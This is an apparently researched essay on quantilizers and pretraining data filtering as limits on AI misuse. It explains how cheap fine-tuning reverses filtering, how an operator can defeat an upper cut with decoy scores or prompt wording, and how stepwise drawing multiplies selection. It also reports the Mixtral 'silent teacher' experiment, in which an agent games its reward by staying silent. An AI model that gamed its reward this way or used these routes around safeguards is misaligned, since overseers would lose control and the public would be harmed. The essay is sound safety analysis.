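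They had some success with a second safeguard, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. It made the models worse at using dangerous passages in the prompt, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together.

Later work suggests that fine-tuning alone can be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered a sensitive class of proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced the unwanted abilities more in larger models and largely preserved other abilities. But they restored the lost performance by training further on the removed data, using only about 80 dollars' worth of computing even for the largest model. They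 estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars for someone who already has suitable data and knows how to use it.

The data may be the harder part to get. O'Brien and colleagues cite a figure of more than $200,000 for making the benchmark and datasets they used, and they suspect that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble.

A developer can also make the missing knowledge harder to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as the stand-in. They filtered the data and then, at every fiftieth step of pretraining, trained the model to predict some of the removed documents badly. At about a billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly the length of a novel, to match an unfiltered model on medical text. With the extra suppression it needed 2.09 million, about twenty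 times as much but still not a great deal of text.

These fine-tuning results are less relevant to a quantilizer, because an operator who can retrain the model can presumably also remove the random draw, and the limit with it. The result about passages in the prompt is more worrying for a system that stays under the developer's control. If the model is stolen, filtering has one advantage over q, since the thief still has to do some work to get around it.

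### Who decides what counts as harmful?

Taylor's bound applies to every non-negative measure of harm at once, so nobody has to choose one. But a developer who samples only good people or deletes harmful actions has to decide who is good or which actions are harmful, so the limit then depends on the developer's values. For example, a method of avoiding government surveillance can help both dissidents and criminals, and people will disagree about whether to delete it.

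Even when people broadly agree about the harm, it is hard to define which text counts as harmful. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of detecting dangerous text, and a large model with written instructions about what to flag performed best on their artificial test documents. But when they added it to their filter for real pretraining data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions. They suggest that the artificial documents may have differed too much from real ones, and that harm is too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt. O'Brien and colleagues set the problem aside and used an existing benchmark as their definition, but acknowledged that real boundaries leave grey areas for people to exploit.

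Filtering especially disadvantages honest specialists, because it removes knowledge by subject, whether the user is a researcher or an attacker. It can also remove some knowledge of related subjects. Rathi and Radford's models lost a little knowledge of biology along with the medical knowledge.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that can reduce this drawback. It concentrates knowledge of a chosen subject in designated parameters, which the developer can then remove. The method gave a better trade-off than filtering and coped well with mislabelled data, though it needs more computing power. Maiwald and colleagues point out that such methods can produce two models, with the more knowledgeable one going only to trusted users. But then somebody has to decide whom to trust, and a quantilizer was attractive partly because it didn't require that decision.

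Outsiders may also have trouble finding out where a company has drawn the line. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that the large AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about what they do in pretraining.

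A list of forbidden actions also brings back the problem quantilizers were meant to solve, which is that nobody can write down every restriction in advance. A misusing operator will look for gaps in the list that an honest operator might never run into. The developer can still use the list for the harms they can name and rely on the harm bound for the rest, but protection against those unnamed harms again depends on how rarely people succeed at causing them when asked.

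## How skilled is an action drawn from the top of the distribution?

The success rate h/q is the probability that a harmful task succeeds, while the competence cap concerns the quality of the chosen action. At the values of q that would make a quantilizer worth using, its typical choice is much better than a typical human attempt. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes a quantilizer as picking "reasonably effective actions" from a human-like distribution, a phrase that suggests only ordinary competence. The effect of q is easiest to see with the base distribution held fixed, but the skill of the result also depends on whose actions the system samples.

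### How quality rises as q falls

Suppose the quality of human attempts at some task follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights. The standard deviation measures how spread out the attempts are, and about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. If the AI ranks the attempts correctly, the average quality of the top fraction q is

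φ(z)/q

standard deviations above the overall average. Here z is the quality that only a fraction q of attempts exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. At q = 0.1, z is 1.28 and the height is 0.1755, so the average is 1.76.

| q | Standard deviations above average | Mark on a test with average 50 and standard deviation 10 | Human attempts at least this good |
|---|---|---|---|
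| 1 | 0 | 50 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 68 | 1 in 25 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 77 | 1 in 260 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 84 | 1 in 2,600 |

So quantilization already fails to cap the AI at the level of a typical human at q = 0.1. Exceeding that level was part of the design's appeal. MIRI hoped that the utility function would lead a quantilizer to good outcomes "in novel ways", which could make it more useful than a digitized human.

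Each tenfold cut in q adds less skill than the one before, while the harm bound gets ten times looser every time. Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 raises the average skill of an action by 1.76 standard deviations, lowering it to 0.01 adds another 0.91, and lowering it to 0.001 adds another 0.70. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes from a similar comparison that quantilizing probably can't compete with using a bigger model and training it for longer.

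But average quality is a poor guide to success at hard tasks. Suppose a task needs an attempt 4 standard deviations above the human average, which about one human attempt in 32,000 achieves. A 0.01-quantilizer succeeds about once in 320 draws, and a 0.001-quantilizer about once in 32. The chance of success is ten times higher with the second, even though its average quality is only slightly higher.

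The normal distribution may also understate how skilled the top actions are. At some tasks, most attempts are poor and a few are many times better than the rest. If quality follows an exponential distribution, which has this shape, the top fraction q averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean at q = 0.1, 4.6 at q = 0.01 and 6.9 at q = 0.001.

Carey tested the effect of q on three simple computer tasks by training agents to imitate only the highest-scoring fraction q of human play. One task rewarded a car for moving right, another rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and the third was a pinball game. Carey mainly wanted to know whether the agents would do what the designer intended. With a misusing operator, the score the agent receives matters more, because it measures what the operator wants. In the car and robot tasks, that score rose as q fell.

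There was no clear trend in pinball. This may be because Carey had recordings of only 380 games, and the best 1 percent of those is fewer than four. A system that has to learn from the attempts above the cut can lose skill as q falls, because fewer attempts remain.

### Skill and luck

An attempt can be unusually good because its author is skilled or lucky. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes both possibilities for a quantilizer built from a model of human text. A single draw gives the work of an ordinary person, or of a very capable one if the prompt specifies one. If the prompt calls for a biologist's work and the system keeps the best of many draws, it may imitate a more capable biologist than the prompt would usually produce, or the usual biologist having the best insight of their life.

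If the base distribution contains only one person's attempts, the above-average ones are due to luck, because the person knows the same things in every attempt but sometimes happens to hit on a better idea. In a large population, the best attempts come mostly from the most able people. Suppose half the variance in quality comes from differences between people and half from each person's good and bad days. A 0.01-quantilizer then typically picks an action by someone about 1.9 standard deviations above average in ability, a level that roughly 3 percent of people reach, on an unusually good day.

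An example with a harmful task shows how much each contributes. Suppose experts make 1 percent of the attempts in the base distribution, and half of their attempts succeed. Novices make the other 99 percent, and one in a thousand of theirs succeeds. The base rate of harm is then

h = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599.

If the AI can tell which attempts will work, a 0.01-quantilizer succeeds about 60 percent of the time (0.00599/0.01). About 83 percent of those successes come from experts, and the rest come from novices who got lucky.

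So the system does better than the experts it imitates, who succeed half the time. At q = 0.005 it would never fail.

Luck alone can produce the same result. A 0.001-quantilizer drawing only on the novices' attempts would also succeed every time, because one in a thousand of those attempts works and the system would keep exactly those. The skill would lie in selecting the attempts, since the novices would be no more skilled than before.

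### When the AI is the better judge

The success rate in this example therefore depends on how well the AI judges attempts that other people came up with.

| What the AI can tell | Success at q = 0.1 | Success at q = 0.01 | Success at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about quality | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Which attempts are by experts | 5.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Which attempts will work | 6.0% | 60% | 100% |

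An AI that can only recognize expert work never does better than an expert, however small q gets, so the competence cap holds. The cap fails when the AI can tell good expert plans from bad ones more reliably than the experts can, or can see that a novice has stumbled on a plan that works. A human reviewer might throw out the novice's plan without reading it. Quantilization restricts the system to human actions, but the system can still use better judgement than humans have to choose among them.

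Selecting a plan can't improve its real odds, so the bottom row of the table assumes that success doesn't depend on events still undecided when the AI chooses, such as next month's weather. It also assumes that the AI can evaluate every possible action. AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* points out that calculating all of their expected utilities isn't practical, so any real system would only approximate a quantilizer.

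Research on forecasting gives some idea of how well AI can judge plans. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models descriptions of two AI research ideas and asked which would work better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers. A system the researchers built for the task chose correctly 63.6 percent of the time in a test of how well its ability generalized.

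Judging 63.6 percent of pairs correctly is far from perfect foresight. If the AI's scores and the true quality both follow a bell curve, that accuracy on random pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 between them. The AI's top 1 percent would then average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 2.67 for a perfect judge. A perfect judge would do better than 1.1 even at q = 0.1. This conversion is rough because the pairs in the test weren't random draws from everything people might try.

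However, the ability can improve with training and doesn't seem to need a very large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards and fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters to pick the winner of each pair. The models' predictions held up when the researchers rephrased the ideas and checked for biases towards longer, newer or earlier-listed ones.

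Training of this kind needs a record of what worked. AI research routinely produces one, but people who attempt harmful tasks presumably publish few results, so an operator would probably have to rely on the AI's general understanding of the world. The cap gets weaker as that understanding improves, even if q and the base distribution stay the same.

### A perfect optimizer with a few bits of choice

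One argument measures the AI's contribution in bits, to make precise the intuition that even a brilliant judge can't do much with little freedom to choose. Picking one of N options takes log2(N) bits, so answering a yes-or-no question takes one bit. According to the argument, a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that has only log2(1/q) bits of choice. That is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1, 6.6 at q = 0.01 and 10 at q = 0.001.

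Suppose a perfect optimizer sees a numbered list of 100 random draws from the base distribution and can only output the number of the action the system will carry out. Its choice conveys at most log2(100), or about 6.6, bits. The list has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one action from the top 1 percent, the part of the distribution that a 0.01-quantilizer draws from. Three more bits would allow a list of 800, which almost certainly contains one. The optimizer therefore needs only a few bits more than log2(1/q) to reach the top fraction q. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, close to the quantilizer's average of 2.67.

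A stronger version of the argument lets the optimizer use its bits to write any short instruction, instead of choosing from a list. A quantilizer matches this optimizer only if every short instruction is reasonably common in the base distribution. This holds for random strings, where any particular seven-bit string turns up once in 128 tries on average, but it needn't hold for human behaviour. Some short command might start a powerful program that hardly anyone would think to run, and a quantilizer based on human actions would hardly ever run it either. So the weaker optimizer, which can only pick from a list of human attempts, is the better comparison.

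The small amount of selection in quantilization gives some support to the competence cap. A written plan takes thousands of bits to specify, and at q = 0.01 the AI's choice accounts for fewer than seven of them. The rest come from the base distribution, so if a task needs knowledge that appears in no human attempt, the AI can't add it through its choice.

But a few bits can make a large difference. Someone trying to pick the one envelope in 128 that contains a prize would win every time with seven bits of advice from a person who knew where it was. Similarly, a harmful task with a base rate of h needs about log2(1/h) bits of selection to succeed reliably. For a rate of one in a million, that is about 20 bits, and q = 0.01 leaves the system 13.3 bits short. Each missing bit halves the chance of success, so the chance is 1 in 10,000.

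The bits argument gives the same answer as h/q because it is the harm bound on a logarithmic scale. It helps just as little when the base rate is high. For example, if one attempt in a hundred succeeds, seven bits are enough to succeed every time.

### Why there is no hard ceiling

An ordinary quantilizer never excludes the best actions. Carey notes that as q approaches zero, the quantilizer picks the best action that has a probability above zero in the base distribution. A hard ceiling at human skill would therefore require a base distribution that gives superhuman actions zero probability.

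A fixed list of things people have done would meet this requirement, but a model that has learned from such a list and can produce new actions probably wouldn't. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that as the number of samples grows, the model may imitate biologists so capable that they are unlikely to exist, or even a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist.

The base distribution can include superhuman actions but make them so improbable that a quantilizer almost never takes one. If their total probability under the base distribution is p, the quantilizer takes one with probability at most p/q. If p is one in a billion and q is 0.01, that probability is at most one in ten million. If q is also one in a billion, the bound rises to 1, and the quantilizer could take a superhuman action every time.

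A developer who relies on this needs q to be much larger than p, but p is hard to know. Testers would have to draw about a billion samples to expect to see a one-in-a-billion action, and they would then have to recognize it.

### Cutting off the very top

An obvious fix is to discard the very best actions as well as the mediocre ones. For example, the system could exclude the top 1 percent and draw from the rest of the top 10 percent. AISafety.info says this is probably a good idea, but that proving it would take many extra assumptions about the utility function, the base distribution or both.

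The upper cut is attractive in the trading example from the beginning because it removes exactly the plan that crashes the market and reduces the average profit only from $69,000 to about $54,000.

Suppose the developer discards the top fraction r of actions and the system draws from the rest of the top fraction q. Each remaining action is then up to 1/(q − r) times as likely as in the base distribution. In the trading example, the multiplier rises from 10 to about 11. This makes the harm bound slightly worse for harms that could lie anywhere in the ranking, which is why Taylor's optimality theorem doesn't support the change. Discarding the top helps if the worst actions are concentrated there.

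With a misusing operator who simply ranks successes first, they are. The chance of success becomes

(h − r)/(q − r)

when h lies between r and q. It is zero if h is below r, and certain if h is above q. Take q = 0.01 and r = 0.001. A task that one action in a million accomplishes used to succeed once in 10,000 draws and now never succeeds. In the example with experts and novices, where h is 0.00599, the success rate only falls from 60 to 55 percent. The upper cut is a true ceiling for very rare achievements, but it does little about harms that a fair number of people can manage.

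The upper cut barely lowers the average quality of the actions drawn. On a bell curve, it falls from 2.67 to 2.59 standard deviations above the mean. An honest operator who wants a common service, such as a competent translation, would notice no difference. But people who need something exceptional, such as a medical discovery that only one action in a million would produce, would never get it from the system.

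Always taking the action at exactly the 99th percentile would be a mistake, because giving a single action a probability of 1 breaks the harm bound.

The ceiling also depends on the operator's honesty. AISafety.info expects the upper cut, in which the developer discards the highest-scoring actions, to help a system that has a sensible utility function and a well-chosen safe distribution. A misusing operator won't supply a sensible utility function, and can protect the actions they want from the cut by scoring other actions above them.

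Suppose an operator wants to crash the market and knows that the system discards the top 1 percent. They write a utility function that gives the highest score to trading on a careful earnings forecast, which has a base probability of 4 percent, and the second-highest score to the plan that causes the crash. The discarded 1 percent then comes out of the forecast plan. The crash plan keeps its full 1 percent of the 9 percent that the system draws from, so the market crashes 11 percent of the time, slightly more often than with no upper cut.

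The operator can do this without precise knowledge of the base distribution. Any harmless decoy or group of decoys will work if its total probability is more than 1 percent and leaves room for the crash plan above the lower cut. Even a tie between the decoy and the crash plan can be enough. When several actions tie at the cut-off, the quantilizer that Turner and Tadepalli define divides the probability among them in proportion to the base distribution. If the upper cut followed the same rule and the operator gave both plans the same top score, four fifths of the crash plan's probability would remain, and the market would crash about 9 percent of the time.

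A developer could respond by basing the upper cut on a separate score that the operator can't change, such as an estimate of how dangerous each action is or how far it exceeds human skill. Decoys would then be useless, but the developer would again need a reliable way to recognize dangerous plans.

Alternatively, the developer could discard rare actions, whatever their score. The operator can't change how rare an action is by rewriting the utility function. This would work for a short list like the ten trading plans, where only the crash plan has a probability as low as 1 percent. It wouldn't work for written plans, because almost any particular page of text is extremely improbable, even a harmless one, so the developer would have to discard nearly everything.

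## How does the choice of base distribution set the limit?

Once a developer chooses q, the limit h/q depends on the base distribution. To build this distribution, the developer has to decide whose actions to sample, what those people are trying to do and with what resources, how much work counts as one action, and how to estimate the probabilities. Any of these decisions can change h by a factor of a thousand.

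### One task, three groups of people

Suppose a harmful task needs a rare skill. The operator is a determined amateur who would succeed one time in 100,000 without the AI. Among the general public, one person in a thousand is a specialist who would succeed 5 percent of the time, and everyone else's chance is negligible. Suppose also that everyone in the base distribution is really attempting the task, so that refusals don't affect the comparison, and that the operator can carry out whatever the system chooses.

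| Base distribution | h | Success at q = 0.01 | Multiple of the operator's chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own actions | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| The general public | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 500 |
| Specialists only | 1 in 20 | certain | 100,000 |

If the base distribution is drawn from specialists, no choice of q gives much protection, because even pure imitation succeeds one time in twenty. The general public is a less safe base than its much lower success rate suggests, because nearly all of its successes come from the specialists in it, and the quantilizer keeps those successes when it discards the other attempts.

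Only the top row limits uplift itself. The harm bound compares the system with the people it samples, whereas uplift compares it with what the operator could do alone. If the operator's chance alone is p, the AI can multiply it by at most

h/(p × q).

When the system samples the operator's own actions, h equals p, and the limit is 1/q for every operator. With any other base, the limit depends on how the operator compares with the people sampled. The public base gives everyone the same 1 in 200 chance. An operator who would succeed alone once in ten million attempts becomes 50,000 times as likely to succeed with the system, while a specialist would be ten times as likely to succeed without it.

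A limit on the multiple still lets skilled operators gain the most in absolute terms. When the base is the operator's own actions, a specialist's chance of success rises from 5 percent to 100 percent. Suppose one specialist and 999 amateurs like the operator above each attempt the task once. Without AI, we'd expect about 0.06 successes. If each of them uses a 0.01-quantilizer based on their own actions, we'd expect about two, one from the specialist and one from all the amateurs combined. The expected number would be about five with the public base and a thousand with the specialist base.

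### Kosoy's proposals, and what they cost

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI safety, has proposed systems that stay close to what their own user might do. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* describes one in which a person and an AI have exactly the same actions available, such as pressing the keys of one keyboard. At each step, the AI either acts or hands the step to the person. It takes only actions it is fairly confident the person could take in that situation, and it hands over less often as it learns.

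Kosoy later suggested a "Hippocratic" principle, which says that an AI shouldn't make things worse than if the user managed alone, judged in expectation by the user's own beliefs. To show that an AI could meet this standard, she described one that quantilizes over short stretches of work. The base distribution is the user's own behaviour, and the score is the chance of eventual success that the user would report at the end of the stretch. An AI could raise that score by deceiving the user, so Kosoy counts deception as a failure. If the user correctly believes the chance of failing soon is at most 1 percent, their own behaviour leads to deception at most 1 percent of the time, and the behaviour of a 0.2-quantilizer does so at most 5 percent of the time.

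Kosoy wanted to protect the user, so some of her assumptions fail under misuse. Her keyboard proposal assumes that the user avoids traps, meaning irreversibly bad actions. A misusing operator may avoid disasters for themselves while trying to cause one for others. The comparison with what the user would do alone still applies, because it doesn't require the user to be good. If the quantilizer draws once, with what the operator would do alone as its base distribution, the public faces at most 1/q times the danger it already faced from that person.

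Honest operators face the same limit. A programmer who would fix a bug in one attempt out of twenty gets the fix every time at q = 0.01, if the AI can tell which attempts work. Somebody who can't program, and would fix it by luck one time in a million, gets it once in 10,000 draws. A person who wants a letter translated from a language they can't read gets practically nothing. The system is most useful to people who could nearly do the job already, but much of the demand for AI comes from people who want things done that they can't do. Kosoy acknowledges that keeping to the user's behaviour is limiting and accepts this in exchange for safety.

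MIRI's announcement of quantilizers mentions a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, that might ease the trade-off by requiring the system to have low impact only within a specified domain. A developer worried about misuse would have to specify a domain that covers the harms they want to prevent. It is unclear how much the variant adds, since *Quantilizers and Generative Models* finds that it seems to lead to the same algorithm as ordinary quantilization and leaves open where the improvement comes from.

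### What the sampled people are told, and what they have to work with

A base distribution also depends on the conditions under which people act. The amateur's chance of 1 in 100,000 might be for an afternoon's attempt. After a year of study, the same person might be as good as a specialist. If the system samples what they would do after that year, h is 1 in 20, and a 0.01-quantilizer always succeeds.

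The limit of 1/q would still hold, but only relative to an operator who had studied for a year. Most people who would use the AI for an afternoon wouldn't study for a year without it, so their real uplift could be 100,000-fold. For the limit to be meaningful, the system has to sample what the operator would have done without the AI, with the time, money and tools they would actually have used. The record of their work also has to come from work done without the AI, because otherwise its earlier help raises the baseline for its later help.

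When the base distribution comes from a language model, the prompt sets these conditions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests describing the writer as "extremely capable" to get performance at the top of the human range, and acknowledges that this raises the odds of a bad outcome. Its example is an imaginary biologist whose beneficial invention turns out to have dangerous side effects. The post describes this as a general problem with giving people more capabilities, including through AI.

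A few words in a prompt can have the same effect as a large change in q. Suppose adding "extremely capable" moves the base distribution from the general public to specialists, raising h from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20. The limit h/q then rises a thousandfold, as it would if q were lowered from 0.01 to 0.00001. A developer who fixes q but lets the operator describe the imagined writer has therefore given the operator control of the limit.

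### A step, a plan or a whole project

The harm bound applies to a single draw, so the developer has to decide how much one draw covers. Suppose the amateur's task has five steps and they would get each one right one time in ten. All five must go right, so their chance of completing the whole project is 1 in 100,000, as before.

| What the system draws | Human chance of getting it right | q | Chance that the project succeeds |
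|---|---|---|---|
| The whole project | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One step at a time | 1 in 10 | 0.01 | certain |
| One step at a time | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | certain |
| One step at a time | 1 in 10 | 0.4 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A 0.01-quantilizer can make each step up to a hundred times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so across five steps it can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely. To match the protection of a single draw of the whole sequence at q = 0.01, a system that draws the five steps separately needs a q of about 0.4, which means it can select only weakly at each step.

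Kosoy's chess example shows that this can happen even when every step looks like something the user might do. The AI repeatedly finds a short series of moves leading to a position that the user would judge to be good but would need luck to reach alone. Over a whole game, Kosoy expects it to play much better than the user, though not as well as an AI that simply tried to win. These accumulated gains help an honest player, but they would also let a misusing operator perform far above their own level.

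Drawing a whole project at once avoids the problem but makes the system less useful for long work. A person who gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes an honest fifty-step project without a mistake about once in 200 attempts. A 0.01-quantilizer that draws whole projects succeeds about half the time, whereas one that draws each step separately always succeeds.

A written plan, drawn once and then followed, also can't respond to surprises. The system could instead draw a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation that might arise. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Kosoy works this out for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. She replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the agent's reward, and shows that there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state and the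 time.

Kosoy describes her result as essentially a generalization of quantilization in repeated games where costs are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a trader whose separate losses add up, but not for a harmful task split into five steps that do no harm until the last one is finished, unless the description of the current state records how far the project has got. In that case, the penalty can fall on the final step because of the steps before it.

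### If you can predict someone exactly, where does the spread come from?

A quantilizer needs a base distribution with some variety in it. A very accurate model of a person might put nearly all the probability on one action. If that action has 99.9999 percent of the probability, a 0.01-quantilizer gives all other actions together at most 0.01 percent. The system then just does what the person would have done anyway. A less accurate model gives more spread, but the spread may reflect the model's shortcomings rather than anything about the person.

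All of the benefit of quantilizing, to honest and misusing operators alike, comes from variation in the amateur's actions that the model can't predict. Suppose a model could predict exactly what the amateur would do on each occasion. The quantilizer would repeat those actions and succeed one time in 100,000, just as the amateur would, so the operator would gain nothing. If the model can't tell which occasions will bring success, it gives success a probability of 1 in 100,000 every time, and the quantilizer raises that to 1 in 1,000.

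One way to get a spread of actions, even when each prediction is nearly certain, is to vary the person's starting conditions at random. The model could predict what the person would do if the options came in a different order, if the room were slightly warmer, or if they had just thought of some random word. People pass over many plans they could have adopted, often because they happened to think of something else, not because they judged those plans to be bad.

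Sampling what a person would do under slightly different conditions should preserve their firm commitments, because someone who would never do a thing in a cool room probably won't do it in a warm one. That is reassuring when the people sampled are decent. But a misusing operator is firmly committed to doing harm, and the changes in conditions affect whether they happen to think of a plan that works. The quantilizer will select the samples in which they do.

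Some changes also make decisions worse. If a person is deciding whether to wear a jacket, changing the temperature in the model leads to bad advice for the real weather. A careful designer could avoid such cases by choosing different variations for different kinds of task.

Choosing the variations is harder to get right, because it determines h. Suppose the model imagines the amateur starting with one of 100,000 words in mind, chosen at random, and exactly one of them prompts the idea that works. Then h is 1 in 100,000. If the designer uses only a thousand technical words, including that one, h becomes 1 in 1,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer succeeds one time in ten. Nothing about the person determines which list is correct. So this answer supplies the missing variety, but the limit then depends on how far the designer lets the imagined person differ from the real one.

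A designer could also build the base distribution without modeling humans, by giving an action a higher probability the less it would change the agent's ability to achieve other goals. But this needs a good measure of impact, and it would give a high probability to a harmful plan whose steps each change very little.

### How a learned model departs from real people

A developer is unlikely to have a list of human actions with reliable probabilities. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes training one model to estimate what a human would do, then training a second to score well without making any action much more likely than the first model does. The second model is an approximate quantilizer, but its limit is relative to the first model's probabilities, which may differ from how likely real people are to take each action.

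Unlike any one writer, a model trained on many people's writing pools what they know. Suppose a harmful task needs two rare skills, and only one in a thousand specialists in either field has both. A model that has learned from both fields might use both skills in the same answer, particularly if the prompt asks for an extremely capable author. This could make h up to a thousand times higher than among real specialists, even though every piece of the answer came from something a person wrote.

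The base can also change over time. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on its own outputs, so that its standard for fairly good biology research gradually rises. If each round used q = 0.1 and the model learned perfectly, h for the general public would rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2 after four rounds. The commenter wonders whether this would be safer than asking for a brilliant biologist straight away. A respondent argues that gradual improvement isn't very comforting, because a continuous path could lead from a typical human to a very dangerous model.

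A learned model is also least reliable about rare actions, which the quantilizer draws on when it selects the top of the ranking. Suppose real people would accomplish a task once in a billion attempts, but the model mistakenly assigns success a probability of 1 in 100,000. Training scores the model on giving high probability to what people actually do, and an excess of 1 in 100,000 elsewhere barely lowers that score. The error therefore survives training, and the quantilizer multiplies it.

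Some of these errors will be outputs that no human would write. If the model only approximates people, the harm bound limits such outputs only through the probability that the model happens to assign them.

### Why a close imitation may still be unsafe

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, formalizes this worry for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to earn reward. Developers of language models often add a penalty for the agent's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base model. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) observes, the best agent under such a penalty preserves the base model's policy while tilting it towards reward, so it also preserves the base model's mistakes about people.

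Cohen and colleagues start from the fact that KL divergence depends on direction. Training on human data produces a model that assigns high probability to what humans do, but the model may still take actions that humans avoid. Suppose a person never takes some action and the model takes it one time in a thousand. The model still predicts the person well, and an agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the person never would. Similarly, a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as its model does, but nothing limits how many times more likely the model makes an action than real people do.

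The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer could run, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the humans well, there is a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, and then predicts that the humans will pursue a particular goal as effectively as possible. No amount of data from before the event can favour one hypothesis over the other.

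The variant's initial disadvantage therefore stays the same, and it depends only on how much longer the variant's program is. If the addition takes 20 bits, the variant keeps at least about a millionth of the original hypothesis's weight. When the unprecedented event occurs, the imitator assigns at least that share of its probability to single-minded pursuit of the goal, even if the real humans would never behave that way. An agent optimizing for the reward can then amplify this small probability.

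More training data helps very little. It makes the simplest event that has never happened more complex to describe, but the theory shows that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Their agent has to wait for an unprecedented event, but a misusing operator could create one by making a request unlike anything in the training data.

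How much this threatens a quantilizer depends on how many draws it makes. At q = 0.01, one draw supplies about 6.6 bits of selection, far too few to make a one-in-a-million behaviour likely. The theorem's extra program must also include a method of searching for good plans, which would presumably take many more than 20 bits, so the imitator's initial probability would be even smaller. But a system that quantilizes each of a hundred steps at q = 0.01 has up to 660 bits in total, and could amplify behaviour to which the imitator assigns an extremely low probability.

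### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent's reward depended on that score. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from the original Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. A nat is the unit of divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

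The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which made mutual silence a dependable way to score. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence and then needed very little to maintain it. With 10 nats, it was only moderately successful, despite using nearly all its budget.

Ten nats is just enough for an agent to always do something that the original model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent while a student said things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent exploited the model's overestimate of how often people are silent, and so moved further from human behaviour than its budget was supposed to allow.

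GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent's teacher in about 85 percent of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent's in about 89 percent. Making the conversations longer without raising the total budget didn't weaken the effect. The teacher was silent about as often as before at 10 nats, and more often at 20.

The experiment shows that an agent can exploit a model's errors about people, but it is only indirect evidence about misuse. Silence is easy to produce, whereas a harmful task that needs a rare skill may require pages of correct detail, which a model is much less likely to produce by mistake. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model and training were too weak to test the theorem directly. A single draw at q = 0.01 is also much more restrictive than either budget, because it allows a divergence of at most 4.6 nats from the base distribution.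 The danger is greater for a model that can already plan well and needs only a small change to start planning for the wrong goal.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) proposes a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen and Hutter had developed earlier with Neel Nanda. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put a harmful action at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and zero, the imitator gives it zero. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help.

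The designer can make it very likely that the set contains the true description of the person. If it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so the harm bound for a quantilizer built on the imitator would hold relative to the real person, not just to a model of them. The imitator's requests for help also become rare over time.

However, nobody knows a practical way to build this imitator. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the plausible hypotheses. Even a perfect imitator would not prevent harmful actions that the people it imitates actually take.

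When the operator may be misusing the system, it also matters whom the system asks. If it asks the operator, they can supply the harmful step themselves, though they then achieve no more than they could have alone. If it asks the developer's staff, the staff have to judge whether the request is legitimate, as they would with any other form of monitoring.

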